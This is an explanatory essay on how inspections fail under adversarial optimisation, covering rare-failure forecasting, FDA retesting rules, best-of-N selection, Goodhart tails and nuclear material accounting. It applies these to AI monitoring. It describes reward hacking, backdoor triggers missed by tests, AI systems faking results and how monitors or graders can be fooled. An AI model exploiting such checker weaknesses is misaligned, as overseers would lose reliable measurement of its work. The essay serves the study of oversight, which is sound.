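A plan based on percentages makes sense only if harm grows with the number of bad items. A buyer who finds 12 bad resistors among 1,200 can return them. Christiano's judge, which would examine a random 1 per cent of burritos, works well against a producer that keeps poisoning them. By the time the producer has poisoned 299, the judge has a 95 per cent chance of having examined at least one. But the judge has a 99 per cent chance of missing any particular poisoned burrito, which is unacceptable if a single one is a disaster. For an AI agent that can delete a company's records or help someone make a weapon, sampling can estimate how often failures happen but can't stop the first one from causing harm. Preventing that harm requires checking every dangerous action before the agent carries it out.

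### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A developer who expects a billion requests can't test three million of them for every kind of failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from each request. A request for dangerous information either succeeds or fails on any one try, but it also has an underlying probability of success, which they call its *elicitation probability*. For some requests that the model nearly always refuses, this probability is tiny but not zero. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so they forecast how the highest probability rises as the number of requests grows.

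Their method relies on a regularity in the extremes of many random quantities. If the highest probability among a set of requests is 10⁻ˣ, *x* tends to shrink by about the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In an invented example, the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so *x* falls by a third, from 6 to 4. At the same rate, *x* would fall to 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000, which is a probability of about one in 60. If the evaluator had sent each of the 1,000 requests once, the test would almost certainly have found no failures. In a deployment a hundred times larger, somebody who found the riskiest request and kept repeating it would probably succeed within 60 tries.

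Jones and colleagues mostly measured such small probabilities by computing how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick but only a stand-in for useful help. They fitted the trend to the ten riskiest requests in a test of 100, 500 or 1,000, and forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. They were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give developers false reassurance.

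A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecasts are still an improvement, because a clean test of 1,000 requests gives almost no information about the riskiest of 90,000. The models were from 2024, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the answers they got. The method also assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same source. If a secret phrase triggers bad behaviour and no test request contains that phrase, the ten riskiest test requests won't reveal the behaviour.

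An average can also hide how failures are spread. A model with a failure rate of 1 per cent might always fail on the same 1 per cent of requests, or it might fail on any request 1 per cent of the time. One clean pass through 299 requests gives the same evidence in both cases, but in the second, an attacker who can repeat a request 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of causing at least one failure. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how much the spread can matter for successes. A small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved mathematics problems 27 per cent of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, ten tries would have produced at least one right answer for 96 per cent of them. The actual figure was 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

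### Testing until something passes

Repeated tries also undermine an ordinary pass/fail test, because anyone who can choose when to stop can take advantage of the instrument's scatter. If a bad item has a 5 per cent chance of passing each test, and the errors are independent, its chance of passing at least once in 14 tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51 per cent. To hold the overall chance at 5 per cent, each of the 14 tests would have to pass a bad item only 0.37 per cent of the time.

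Drug regulators have long dealt with this. In *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* (1993), the federal district court in New Jersey considered what a manufacturer may do when a batch fails a laboratory test. Barr had a fixed rule for chemical tests. If a check of the laboratory's work didn't explain the failure, two other analysts retested the same sample. If both retests passed and the average of the three results was within the limits, Barr released the batch. With limits of 90 and 110 per cent of the labelled strength, Barr would have released a batch with results of 89, 91 and 91.

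The court rejected that rule, but it also rejected as extreme the government's view that a batch must always be discarded after one unexplained failure. The firm had to investigate the failure first. Retesting could then help determine whether the failure was a fluke, but the firm's procedure had to specify in advance when testing would end and the batch would be rejected if the results were still unsatisfactory. The court left the number of retests to scientific judgment. Citing a government inspector, it noted that three passes out of four, or five out of six, could not outweigh a failure, but that seven out of eight possibly could.

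FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) is the agency's current guidance. It isn't legally binding, but it sets out what inspectors expect. It describes "testing into compliance", or retesting until a result passes, as unscientific and objectionable. Firms should fix the maximum number of retests beforehand, keep to it, and report every result, including the failures. They also shouldn't use an average to hide a failing result. Results of 89, 90 and 91 average 90, which is just within the limits, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. Results of 80, 85 and 105 also average 90, but suggest that something is wrong with the measurement or the batch.

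The guidance includes a case in which releasing a batch may be justified. The batch first reads 89.5, and seven retests read between 98.8 and 99.1. The investigation finds no laboratory error and nothing unusual in production, the process has a good history, and the batch's other tests agree with the retests. A firm might then conclude that the first result was wrong. The Barr case mentions the same proportion of seven passes to one failure, but the firm also needs the other evidence to support its conclusion.

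Firms still break these rules. *FDA warns drugmakers over contamination controls, inadequate investigations*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, covers a warning to Spa De Soleil. The Californian maker of skin products kept testing to obtain passing results, and it failed to properly investigate 51 bad results between May 2024 and July 2025. According to RAPS's *FDA cites firms for CGMP violations, failure to submit PMA application*, Active Cosmetics Manufacturing released batches because they passed retests, without thoroughly investigating why they had originally failed.

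Software developers do much the same when they rerun a failed automatic test until it passes. With AI systems, what a rerun shows depends on whether it repeats the scoring or the task. Asking an AI judge to score the same answer again is a retest, and seven good scores after a bad one may well show that the bad score was a fluke. Asking the model for a new answer produces a new item. If an agent leaks a password in one run and behaves well in the next seven, the leak still happened, and the best estimate of its leak rate is one in eight. FDA makes a similar distinction for tests of whether tablets in a batch are uniform. An extreme result may be an accurate reading of an uneven product, so the laboratory can't dismiss it as an outlier.

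### Generating answers until a checker accepts one

Many programs built on language models keep generating answers until a checker, such as a test suite or an AI judge, accepts one. Wrong answers still accumulate among the accepted ones, even though the checker tests each answer only once.

Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's answers are correct, and that the checker accepts all of those and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 correct ones and 45 wrong ones pass, so 69 per cent of accepted answers are correct. Further tries make it likelier that the checker accepts something, but they don't change that share. If *a* is the chance that an answer is both correct and accepted (here 0.10), and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all (here 0.145), the chance of ending up with a correct answer after at most *N* tries is

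(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

The second factor approaches 1 as *N* grows, and *a*/*s* is the 69 per cent. For 1,000 equally hard problems, the formula gives:

| Tries allowed | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 45 | 855 |
| 6 | 420 | 189 | 391 |
| 30 | 683 | 308 | 9 |

If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, there is no limit on how much repeated attempts can help. Programs that check formal mathematical proofs come close to this, so making thousands of attempts is a sound strategy for proofs but not for essays.

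Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on two sets of short programming problems. They let models try repeatedly against the original, fairly thin tests, then ran the accepted programs through much larger suites. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, so some weak models could never match a single try by GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, even with unlimited computing. The models are old, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any checker that passes some wrong answers.

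Two error rates are easy to confuse here. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 31 per cent in the example above. Iyengar reports the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, which is 5 per cent in that example. The two rates can move in opposite directions. On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar found that wrong answers from more capable models were more likely to pass. But if a model is right 80 per cent of the time and a fifth of its errors get past the checker, only about 5 per cent of its accepted answers are wrong.

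Adding judges helps if their mistakes are independent. If three judges each accept 5 per cent of wrong answers independently, a majority of them accepts only 0.7 per cent, and the ceiling rises from 69 per cent to 94. But real judges tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six judges out of eight. A majority vote can then be worse than a single judge. Suppose one wrong answer in 12 is plausible enough to fool 60 per cent of judges, and the other wrong answers fool none. A single judge still accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers, but a majority of a large panel accepts nearly all the plausible ones, or 8.3 per cent of wrong answers, and the ceiling drops to 57 per cent.

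Iyengar proves in general that, with unlimited tries, voting lowers the ceiling if it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. The real judges met this condition on the mathematics problems but not on a set of hard science questions, so an evaluator has to measure whether it holds. Iyengar's method estimates these rates from a small set of labelled answers and uses them to divide a budget between generating and checking. On new tasks it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible division, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. The method was no better than simple curve-fitting at forecasting how often at least one of many answers would be correct.

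The table above assumes that all problems are equally hard, which makes long searches look more reliable than they are. Suppose instead that the model gets half the problems right 20 per cent of the time and can't solve the other half at all. It is still right 10 per cent of the time overall, and 69 per cent of the answers accepted on a first try are correct. But the solvable problems soon drop out of the search, so more and more of the later acceptances are wrong answers to problems the model can't solve. Only 33 per cent of the answers accepted on the tenth try are correct, and only 5 per cent on the twentieth. If the program keeps going until the checker has accepted an answer to every problem, 42 per cent of the accepted answers will be correct.

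This helps to explain why Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of tries was often below ten, even when computing cost nothing. They counted a correct program as a gain and a wrong one as a loss. When the loss is larger than the gain, the best number of tries for a weak model can be zero.

The number of tries is therefore evidence about whether the answer is correct, but a user who sees only the accepted program can't tell whether it passed on the first try or the twentieth. The FDA expects drug makers to report failed tests along with passing ones. Reporting the rejected attempts along with the accepted program would give users similar information.

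## What happens when the producer optimises the reading

A program that generates answers until a checker accepts one benefits from the checker's mistakes, even without being designed to. A producer who knows where an inspection is weak can exploit that weakness deliberately, and the inspection's risk figures then no longer apply.

### Resistors made to pass

OIML's consumer's risk of 1 per cent for the resistors assumes that the machine's output centres on 1,500 ohms, whatever the inspector does. Suppose instead that slightly high resistors are cheaper, so the supplier resets the machine to make nothing but resistors of 1,500.21 ohms, just outside the tolerance limit of 1,500.2. A resistor still passes if it reads 1,500.18 or less, and the meter's standard uncertainty is still 0.04 ohms. The share that passes is

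Φ((1,500.18 − 1,500.21)/0.04) = Φ(−0.75) = 0.227.

About 23 per cent of the resistors pass, and every one of them is bad. The meter and limits have not changed, but the consumer's risk has risen from 1 to 23 per cent of production, and the share of shipped resistors that are bad has risen from about 1 per cent to 100 per cent.

The supplier could do even better by studying the meter. The 0.04 ohms includes the uncertainty of the meter's calibration, and the calibration error is the same for every resistor. A buyer who doesn't know the size of that error can only include it in the uncertainty, but a supplier can find it by comparing a few readings with those of a better meter. If the meter reads 0.03 ohms low, resistors of 1,500.21 ohms read 1,500.18 on average, and about half of them pass.

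An alert buyer might notice the change, because the inspection now rejects 77 per cent of the resistors instead of 16 per cent, and the readings of those that pass cluster just under the limit. A buyer who learns only that each resistor passed would not see either sign.

### Choosing the highest reading

A producer can also exploit a gauge's errors without knowing anything about them, by making many items and delivering the one with the highest reading. AI developers often do this through *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes *N* answers to a request, another model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

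Suppose that true values and errors are independent, that both follow a standard normal distribution, and that the reading is their sum. True value and error contribute equally to the variance of the readings, so on average each makes up half of any particular reading. An item that reads 4 therefore has an expected true value of 2.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. Readings are spread √2 times as widely, so the winner's reading averages 3.24 × √2, or 4.58. Half of that is error, which leaves an expected true value of 2.29. With 100 candidates, the winner's reading averages 3.55 and its true value 1.77, so in this case the larger search finds a better candidate on average.

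An error that is the same for every item does no harm here. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, adding a constant to all the scores leaves their order unchanged. Errors that differ between items do cause harm, because the search favours items with large errors.

### One bad reading in a thousand

Now suppose the gauge also reads 10 too high on one item in 1,000, at random. Such an item gets a higher reading than nearly any ordinary one, but its true value averages 0 because the fault is unrelated to quality.

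Among 100 candidates, the chance that none has the fault is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 0.905. The expected true value of the winner is then roughly

0.905 × 1.77 + 0.095 × 0 = 1.60.

Among 1,000 candidates, the chance that none has the fault is only 0.368, so this case contributes 0.368 × 2.29 = 0.84 to the average. When two or more candidates have the fault, the search picks the faulty candidate with the highest reading, which tends to be a fairly good item. This adds about 0.12 to the average, for a total of 0.97. With 100 candidates, it adds less than 0.01.

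| Candidates | True value of the winner, no faults | True value, with faults | Reading, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.61 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.97 | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.06 | 12.1 |

Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 doubles the reading and cuts the true value by 40 per cent. The true value recovers slightly at 10,000 because every fault has the same size, so the search can again favour the better candidates among the ten or so that are faulty. If faults varied widely in size, the search would mostly favour the candidates with the largest faults.

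A gauge study would probably miss this problem. The fault lowers the correlation between reading and true value only from 0.71 to 0.69, and a study of 100 random items has a 90 per cent chance of including no faulty ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a smaller example, with three possible outputs. The worst output has the highest score, but the model initially produces it only 2 per cent of the time. The score looks informative at first because the better of the two common outputs scores higher than the other.

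Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general limit on what small searches can reveal. If two gauges differ only in how they treat the top share *δ* of readings, the average true value of their best-of-*N* winners can differ by at most *Nδ* times the range of true values. A flaw confined to the top thousandth therefore has little effect on a best-of-10 search, so a developer who sees quality rise as *N* increases to 10 can't conclude that it will keep rising.

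### Heavy and light tails

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How far the law holds depends largely on how quickly very large errors and very large true values become rare, which is described by the tails of their distributions.

A reading of 10 could come from a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or from an ordinary true value of 0 and an error of 10. If true values and errors are both standard normal, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second. If the true values are still normal but the chance of an error above *x* falls only as 1/*x*³, an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 items, while an error above 5 together with a true value above 5 occurs about twice in a billion, so almost every item with such a reading is an ordinary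 one with a huge error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turned this into a theorem about a producer who accepts only readings above a threshold *t*. Write *V* for the true value and *X* for the error. As *t* rises, the expected true value of the accepted items returns to the average of all items, so strong selection gains nothing. The theorem requires *V* and *X* to be independent and *V* to have a finite mean. The errors must be *subexponential*, which means that a very large sum of two independent errors almost always comes from one of them alone. Large true values must also be much rarer than large errors, so that for some *p* > 1

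*t*ᵖ Pr(*V* > *t*)/Pr(*X* > *t*) → 0.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that stricter selection raises the expected true value without limit under three conditions. The errors must be independent of the true values, the tail of the errors must shrink faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, and the true values must have no upper bound.

Many true values do have an upper bound. A program can't be more than correct, for instance. For that case, with independent errors, Gui and colleagues work out what happens as the search grows:

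| Distribution of errors | True value of the winner |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential on both sides) | Rises, then levels off below the maximum |
| Power law | Returns to the average of unselected items, often after an initial rise |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had earlier found that the goal levels off when errors are exponential, and rises and then falls when they follow a power law. They call the first "weak" and the second "strong" Goodhart. They also offer a rough rule for thick-tailed errors: if the correlation between measure and goal is *ρ*, selecting a smaller share than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) may be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.99, that share is 14 per cent, and safely picking the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too strict for normal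 errors, and can also be too strict when the goal itself has a long tail. In one such example, the harm began only when about one item in four million was selected.

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. If the error's spread depends on the true value, selecting for high readings can fail even when the errors are normal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the gauge is exact except on mediocre items, those with true values between −1 and 1, where its error has a standard deviation of 2. Extreme readings then come almost entirely from mediocre items, and no amount of selection raises the expected true value above 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the expected true value can even fall without limit as selection increases, although the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, provided their tails are thickest for the worst items.

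A simulation of 100,000 versions of a content recommendation algorithm used a measure that underestimated how easily users become addicted. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the real goal. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, scored 986 on the real goal. The best version available scored 56,539 on that goal.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-*N* as a contest between the top-scoring right answer and the top-scoring wrong one. Suppose right answers have a mean score *μ*₁ and standard deviation *σ*₁, and wrong ones a lower mean *μ*₂ but a larger standard deviation *σ*₂. With normal scores, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

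*N* = exp[(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)²/(2(*σ*₂ − *σ*₁)²)].

If right answers score 2 points higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1, this gives about 3,000 when the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, and about 7 when they have a standard deviation of 2. A larger spread among the wrong answers' scores seems quite plausible, since there are many more ways to be wrong than right.

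### What happens with real scoring models

Developers often train a language model to score highly on a *reward model*, which has learned to score answers from people's choices between them. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that as optimisation against such a score gets stronger, the quality measured by a better judge first rises and then falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the amount of data used to train the reward model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

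They used a large reward model in place of people's true preferences and trained smaller models on up to 300,000 of its choices. They then used the smaller models' scores to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest true gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of training choices. If it were exactly proportional, doubling the gain from 1,000 choices would take a trillion. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to choosing among draws from a normal distribution with noisy feedback, much like the example without faults.

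Gui and colleagues looked for harmful tails in public data covering 13 reward models and five kinds of task. In six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than average. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked when the highest-scoring program was chosen from 2, and was 5.9 percentage points lower when it was chosen from 32. With three other models, choosing the higher-scoring of two programs was worse than choosing at random. For the other combinations, the data can't rule out harm when choosing from more than 32 answers.

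The same task can give different results with different models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as *N* grew. But Gui and colleagues tested four other scoring set-ups on GSM8K, with up to 256 answers, and found no statistically supported fall.

Training can go wrong in the same way as selection. The legal model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) earned steadily higher scores during training, but its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers changed from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on only four. They also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

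It is less clear whether heavy tails cause such failures. Kwa and colleagues examined two fairly small reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed, even after a search for text with extreme scores. They suspect that the decline Gao, Schulman and Hilton found came from errors that depend on quality. Gui and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The share of correct answers among the top scorers predicted very well where limiting the search would help, but the spread of the top scores predicted it poorly. A developer therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether the highest-scoring answers are good, and has to check some of them against the truth.

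### Limiting the search

Capping *N* is the most direct remedy. Best-of-*N* makes any item at most *N* times as likely to be selected as it would be in a single draw, so if a fault affects one item in a million, the faulty item wins at most 100 in a million best-of-100 searches. When the gauge is sound, the cap makes the selected items worse on average. In the example without faults, going from 1,000 candidates to 100 lowers the expected true value from 2.29 to 1.77.

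Gui and colleagues chose caps on one half of their labelled data and tested them on the other. For the six combinations with bad tails, the caps raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points over best of 32. Across all 65 combinations the gain was under 1 point, because most needed no cap. A softer rule, which sometimes picks an answer other than the top-scoring one, did about as well. HedgeTune, the method in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), also adjusts how hard to optimise.

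Yano and colleagues propose a way to stop early without labels. They fit two normal distributions to the scores and assume that the one with the higher mean represents the right answers. That assumption fails if a judge generally prefers polished wrong answers, and the calculation does not detect the failure.

In training, developers usually limit how far the model may drift from its starting point, as measured by the *KL divergence*. The divergence of a new distribution *P* from the original *Q* is the sum of *P* log(*P*/*Q*) over all outputs. The usual formula for best of *N*, log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, gives a divergence of about 3.6 for best of 100.

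Kwa and colleagues prove that this limit offers no guarantee when scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the chance of a score above *x* is 1/*x*³, so one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A model that produces such scores once in a thousand outputs, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 1.5 at a divergence of only 0.013. Training may not find this model, but the limit wouldn't exclude it. If scores were standard normal, making scores above 1,000 equally common would take a divergence of about 500. Capping *N* is safer when tails are heavy, because it limits how much likelier each output can become. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also concludes that best-of-*N* avoids the severe form of the problem, but for a class of tails that excludes power laws like the one above.

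### Paying only for a pass

A task-setter can also give no extra reward for a match closer than the tolerance requires. In an instrument-relative specification, any strawberry that matches the reference within the limits then passes, and the producer has no reason to look for extreme readings, where the errors are largest.

How well this works depends on the limit. For the gauge with one fault in 1,000, about 8 per cent of ordinary items meet a limit of 2. An item chosen at random from all those that read at least 2 has a 1.3 per cent chance of having the fault, and its expected true value is 1.30. If the limit is 5, only one ordinary item in 5,000 qualifies, so the chance that the chosen item has the fault rises to about 83 per cent and its expected true value falls to 0.45. The limit should therefore be one that honest work can easily meet. Setting it very high for safety can make accepting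 a faulty item more likely.

Ignoring readings beyond a limit also discards information that sometimes matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that trades shares. If its reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, a ruinous loss is penalised no more than a large one.

Paying only for a pass doesn't stop a producer from looking for bad items that pass. The resistor inspection already worked this way, and 23 per cent of the displaced resistors passed. If the supplier earns the same for every accepted resistor and loses only the production cost of a rejected one, it has to make about 4.4 bad resistors for each that passes, so cheating is cheaper whenever a bad resistor costs less than 23 per cent as much as a good one. With a guard band of 0.08 ohms instead of 0.02, only 1.2 per cent pass, so a bad resistor would have to cost less than 1.2 per cent as much. No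 resistor just outside tolerance is that cheap to make, but an AI system may be able to fake a research result for far less than 1 per cent of the cost of doing the research.

Even when a task is pass/fail, the producer can still maximise the probability of passing. Yudkowsky's worry about fortresses around the strawberries therefore applies, because an AI can always do more to make a pass slightly more likely.

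### Adding a gauge or retraining it

Selection does not inflate the winner's reading on a second gauge if that gauge plays no part in the selection and its errors are independent of the first gauge's. The winner among 1,000 ordinary items, which read 4.58 on the first gauge, will average 2.29 on the second. An item that won because of the fault will read about 10 on the first and about 0 on the second. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgments for this purpose, along with safety tests and adversarial prompts.

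The second gauge loses this advantage once the producer can search for items that score well on both. If each gauge has an independent fault on one item in 1,000, both will be wrong on one item in a million. A search of 1,000 items will rarely find such an item, but a search of several million probably will. If the two gauges share a fault, the second adds no protection against it.

A second gauge can also be too general. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robots trained on scores from a model that watches them. Separate measurements in the simulator showed that the robots' overall success rose while one kind of failure became more common, so someone who checked only the overall success rate would have approved the training.

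Retraining the gauge removes known faults. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. It proposes updating the reward model throughout training, using the internal states of the model being trained, so that the scores don't stay fixed long enough to exploit. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the scores of answers that look unusual. Accuracy on GSM8K then kept improving as *N* grew, though such a penalty can also lower the score of an answer that is unusual because it is better.

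The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining brings smaller and smaller gains. The example with faults suggests that this is partly because rarer faults remain after each repair. A search through 1,000 items tends to reveal faults that occur about once in 1,000 items, and a longer search will find the rarer ones. Each retraining also produces a new gauge, which needs its own agreement study, and its scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

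## Measurement practices built for opponents

Retraining a gauge fixes a fault only after someone has found it. Nuclear inspectors, anti-doping laboratories and the officials who check petrol pumps assume from the start that some of the people they inspect are looking for such faults. They have developed rules for dealing with this, most of which have a counterpart in AI testing.

### Accounting for plutonium

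The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert material from civilian nuclear plants into weapons. Its basic method is bookkeeping. A plant starts a period with a measured inventory *B*, takes in *X*, sends out *Y* and ends with a measured inventory *E*. The *material unaccounted for*, or MUF, is the amount that should be left minus the amount that is left:

MUF = *B* + *X* − *Y* − *E*.

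In a store of countable items, such as fuel assemblies, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. The IAEA's safeguards glossary explains that in plants handling powders and liquids, the MUF should be nonzero even if everyone is honest, because all four terms in the calculation contain measurement errors. Those errors combine to give the MUF a standard deviation, *σ*.

Suppose the inspectors raise an alarm whenever the MUF exceeds 1.645*σ*. If nothing is missing and the errors are normal, this happens 5 per cent of the time. If the plant has lost an amount *L*, the readings centre on *L* instead of zero, and the chance of an alarm is

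Φ(*L*/*σ* − 1.645).

This equals 95 per cent when *L*/*σ* − 1.645 = 1.645, so the loss has to be 3.29*σ*. Inspectors would detect a loss of 2*σ* only 64 per cent of the time, and a loss of 1*σ* 26 per cent.

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, revisits a calculation that Marvin Miller of MIT made in 1990 for Japan's Rokkasho plant. The plant is designed to extract plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent reactor fuel a year, containing about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium, as inferred from the figures. With a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent, *σ* is about 75 kilograms, and the loss that would raise an alarm 95 per cent of the time is 3.29*σ*, or 246 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which somebody might make a bomb. If 8 kilograms went missing in a year, the chance of an alarm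 would be 6.2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent when nothing is missing.

Detecting a loss of 8 kilograms reliably from an annual balance would require an uncertainty of about 0.03 per cent. The alternative is to calculate the balance more often. About 144 kilograms pass through in a week, so with an uncertainty of 1 per cent, a weekly balance could detect a loss of 4.7 kilograms, if errors in measuring the inventory are negligible. Miller also concluded that weekly balances could detect the sudden loss of a significant quantity. But a full stocktake of a large plant takes about a week, so inspectors have to estimate what is in the tanks while the plant runs. *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (Richet, 2014) describes how the IAEA introduced this method at a Japanese site from 1999, because standard accounting wasn't sufficient for the site's four large plutonium facilities.

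More frequent balances also bring more false alarms. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per test, 52 weekly tests would produce two or three a year. The IAEA's glossary gives 1 per cent as a typical rate, which would mean about one every two years but would raise the detectable loss from 3.29*σ* to 3.97*σ*. Inspectors who report a theft may well be wrong, but if they wait for certainty they may miss the deadline for a useful warning (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014, *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*). Frequent false alarms can also lead operators to ignore the system or switch it off.

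Resolving an alarm can be expensive. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the MUF had reached about 69 kilograms by 1994. Even if all of it was powder stuck in the equipment, the operator's detector could measure such powder only to within about 15 per cent, or 10 kilograms, so the IAEA couldn't rule out the loss of a significant quantity. According to Lyman, the operator spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment, and announced in late 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kilograms.

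A clean result is therefore informative only if the inspector also states the smallest loss the test would have caught. Kuperman and colleagues complain that when the IAEA could not meet its original detection goal, it temporarily adopted one based on what its measurements could achieve. AI evaluators may be tempted to do the same. A developer who reports that monitoring found no sabotage should also report how often the monitor finds sabotage that testers have planted.

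Computing time is one of the few things in AI that can be accounted for in the same way as plutonium, by comparing the amount supplied with the amount recorded. A cluster of 10,000 chips supplies 240,000 chip-hours a day, which should equal the time spent on known jobs plus idle time. If the standard uncertainty of that balance is 1 per cent of the supply, or 2,400 chip-hours, an unauthorised job would have to use about 7,900 chip-hours in a day for the operator to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

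### Seals, cameras and surprise visits

The plant's records could be false, so inspectors also measure a random sample of containers themselves. The IAEA's glossary gives the sample size as

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*)), rounded up,

where *N* is the number of containers, *β* is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion, and *D* is the smallest number of defective containers that could add up to a significant quantity. For 1,000 containers holding 2 kilograms each, *D* is 4, and a 90 per cent chance of detection requires 438 measurements, assuming that a measurement always reveals a defect.

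This plan starts from the amount that would do serious harm, whereas a factory plan starts from a tolerable percentage of bad items. If a single action by an AI agent could be disastrous, *D* is 1 and the formula becomes *N*(1 − *β*), so a 90 per cent chance of catching that action requires checking 90 per cent of all actions.

Between visits, inspectors rely on *containment and surveillance*, mainly seals and cameras. If the seal on a measured container is intact, they may not need to measure the contents again. IAEA inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. They have to examine the seal, the way it is attached, and the container. A broken seal doesn't prove that anything is missing, so inspectors have to measure the material to find out. Kuperman and colleagues add that cameras and seals can't cover much of a reprocessing plant, because it has so many pipes, valves and tanks.

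Inspectors also make random visits at short notice. Operators of fuel fabrication plants regularly submit operating data to an electronic mailbox, so the IAEA already has a recent declaration when inspectors arrive. An AI evaluator can similarly have an agent submit its results and logs before anyone chooses which to examine closely.

Rokkasho also has sensors that record the level, density and temperature of the liquid in its tanks. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, describes using such sensors to check declared transfers against what happened in the tanks. When one kind of instrument fails, another kind can still detect the problem. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked solution containing an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium into the building. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning, and the first warning came from the plutonium accounts, about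 eight months after the leak began.

At Rokkasho, the IAEA shares a laboratory with the plant's operator, an arrangement Lyman criticises because it creates opportunities for tampering. An AI grader that runs on the same computer as the agent it grades has a similar weakness. An isolated grader runs elsewhere, receives the finished work and keeps its own files out of the agent's reach. Isolation was one of the precautions that nearly eliminated the exploits in Thaman's benchmark. It protects the readings from tampering, but it doesn't correct a grader's bias toward long answers.

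### Drug tests for athletes

Anti-doping laboratories have to catch cheating without wrongly accusing honest athletes. For most banned substances, any confirmed trace counts against the athlete, but the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets thresholds for a few. Salbutamol, an asthma drug that athletes may inhale in limited doses, has a threshold of 1,000 nanograms per millilitre of urine. At that level, a laboratory's standard uncertainty may be at most 100. Multiplying this by 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence, adding the result to the threshold and rounding up gives a decision limit of 1,200. This margin, called a guard band, favours the athlete because the authorities have to prove the violation. An evaluator should allow a similar margin before accusing a developer of cheating on a benchmark.

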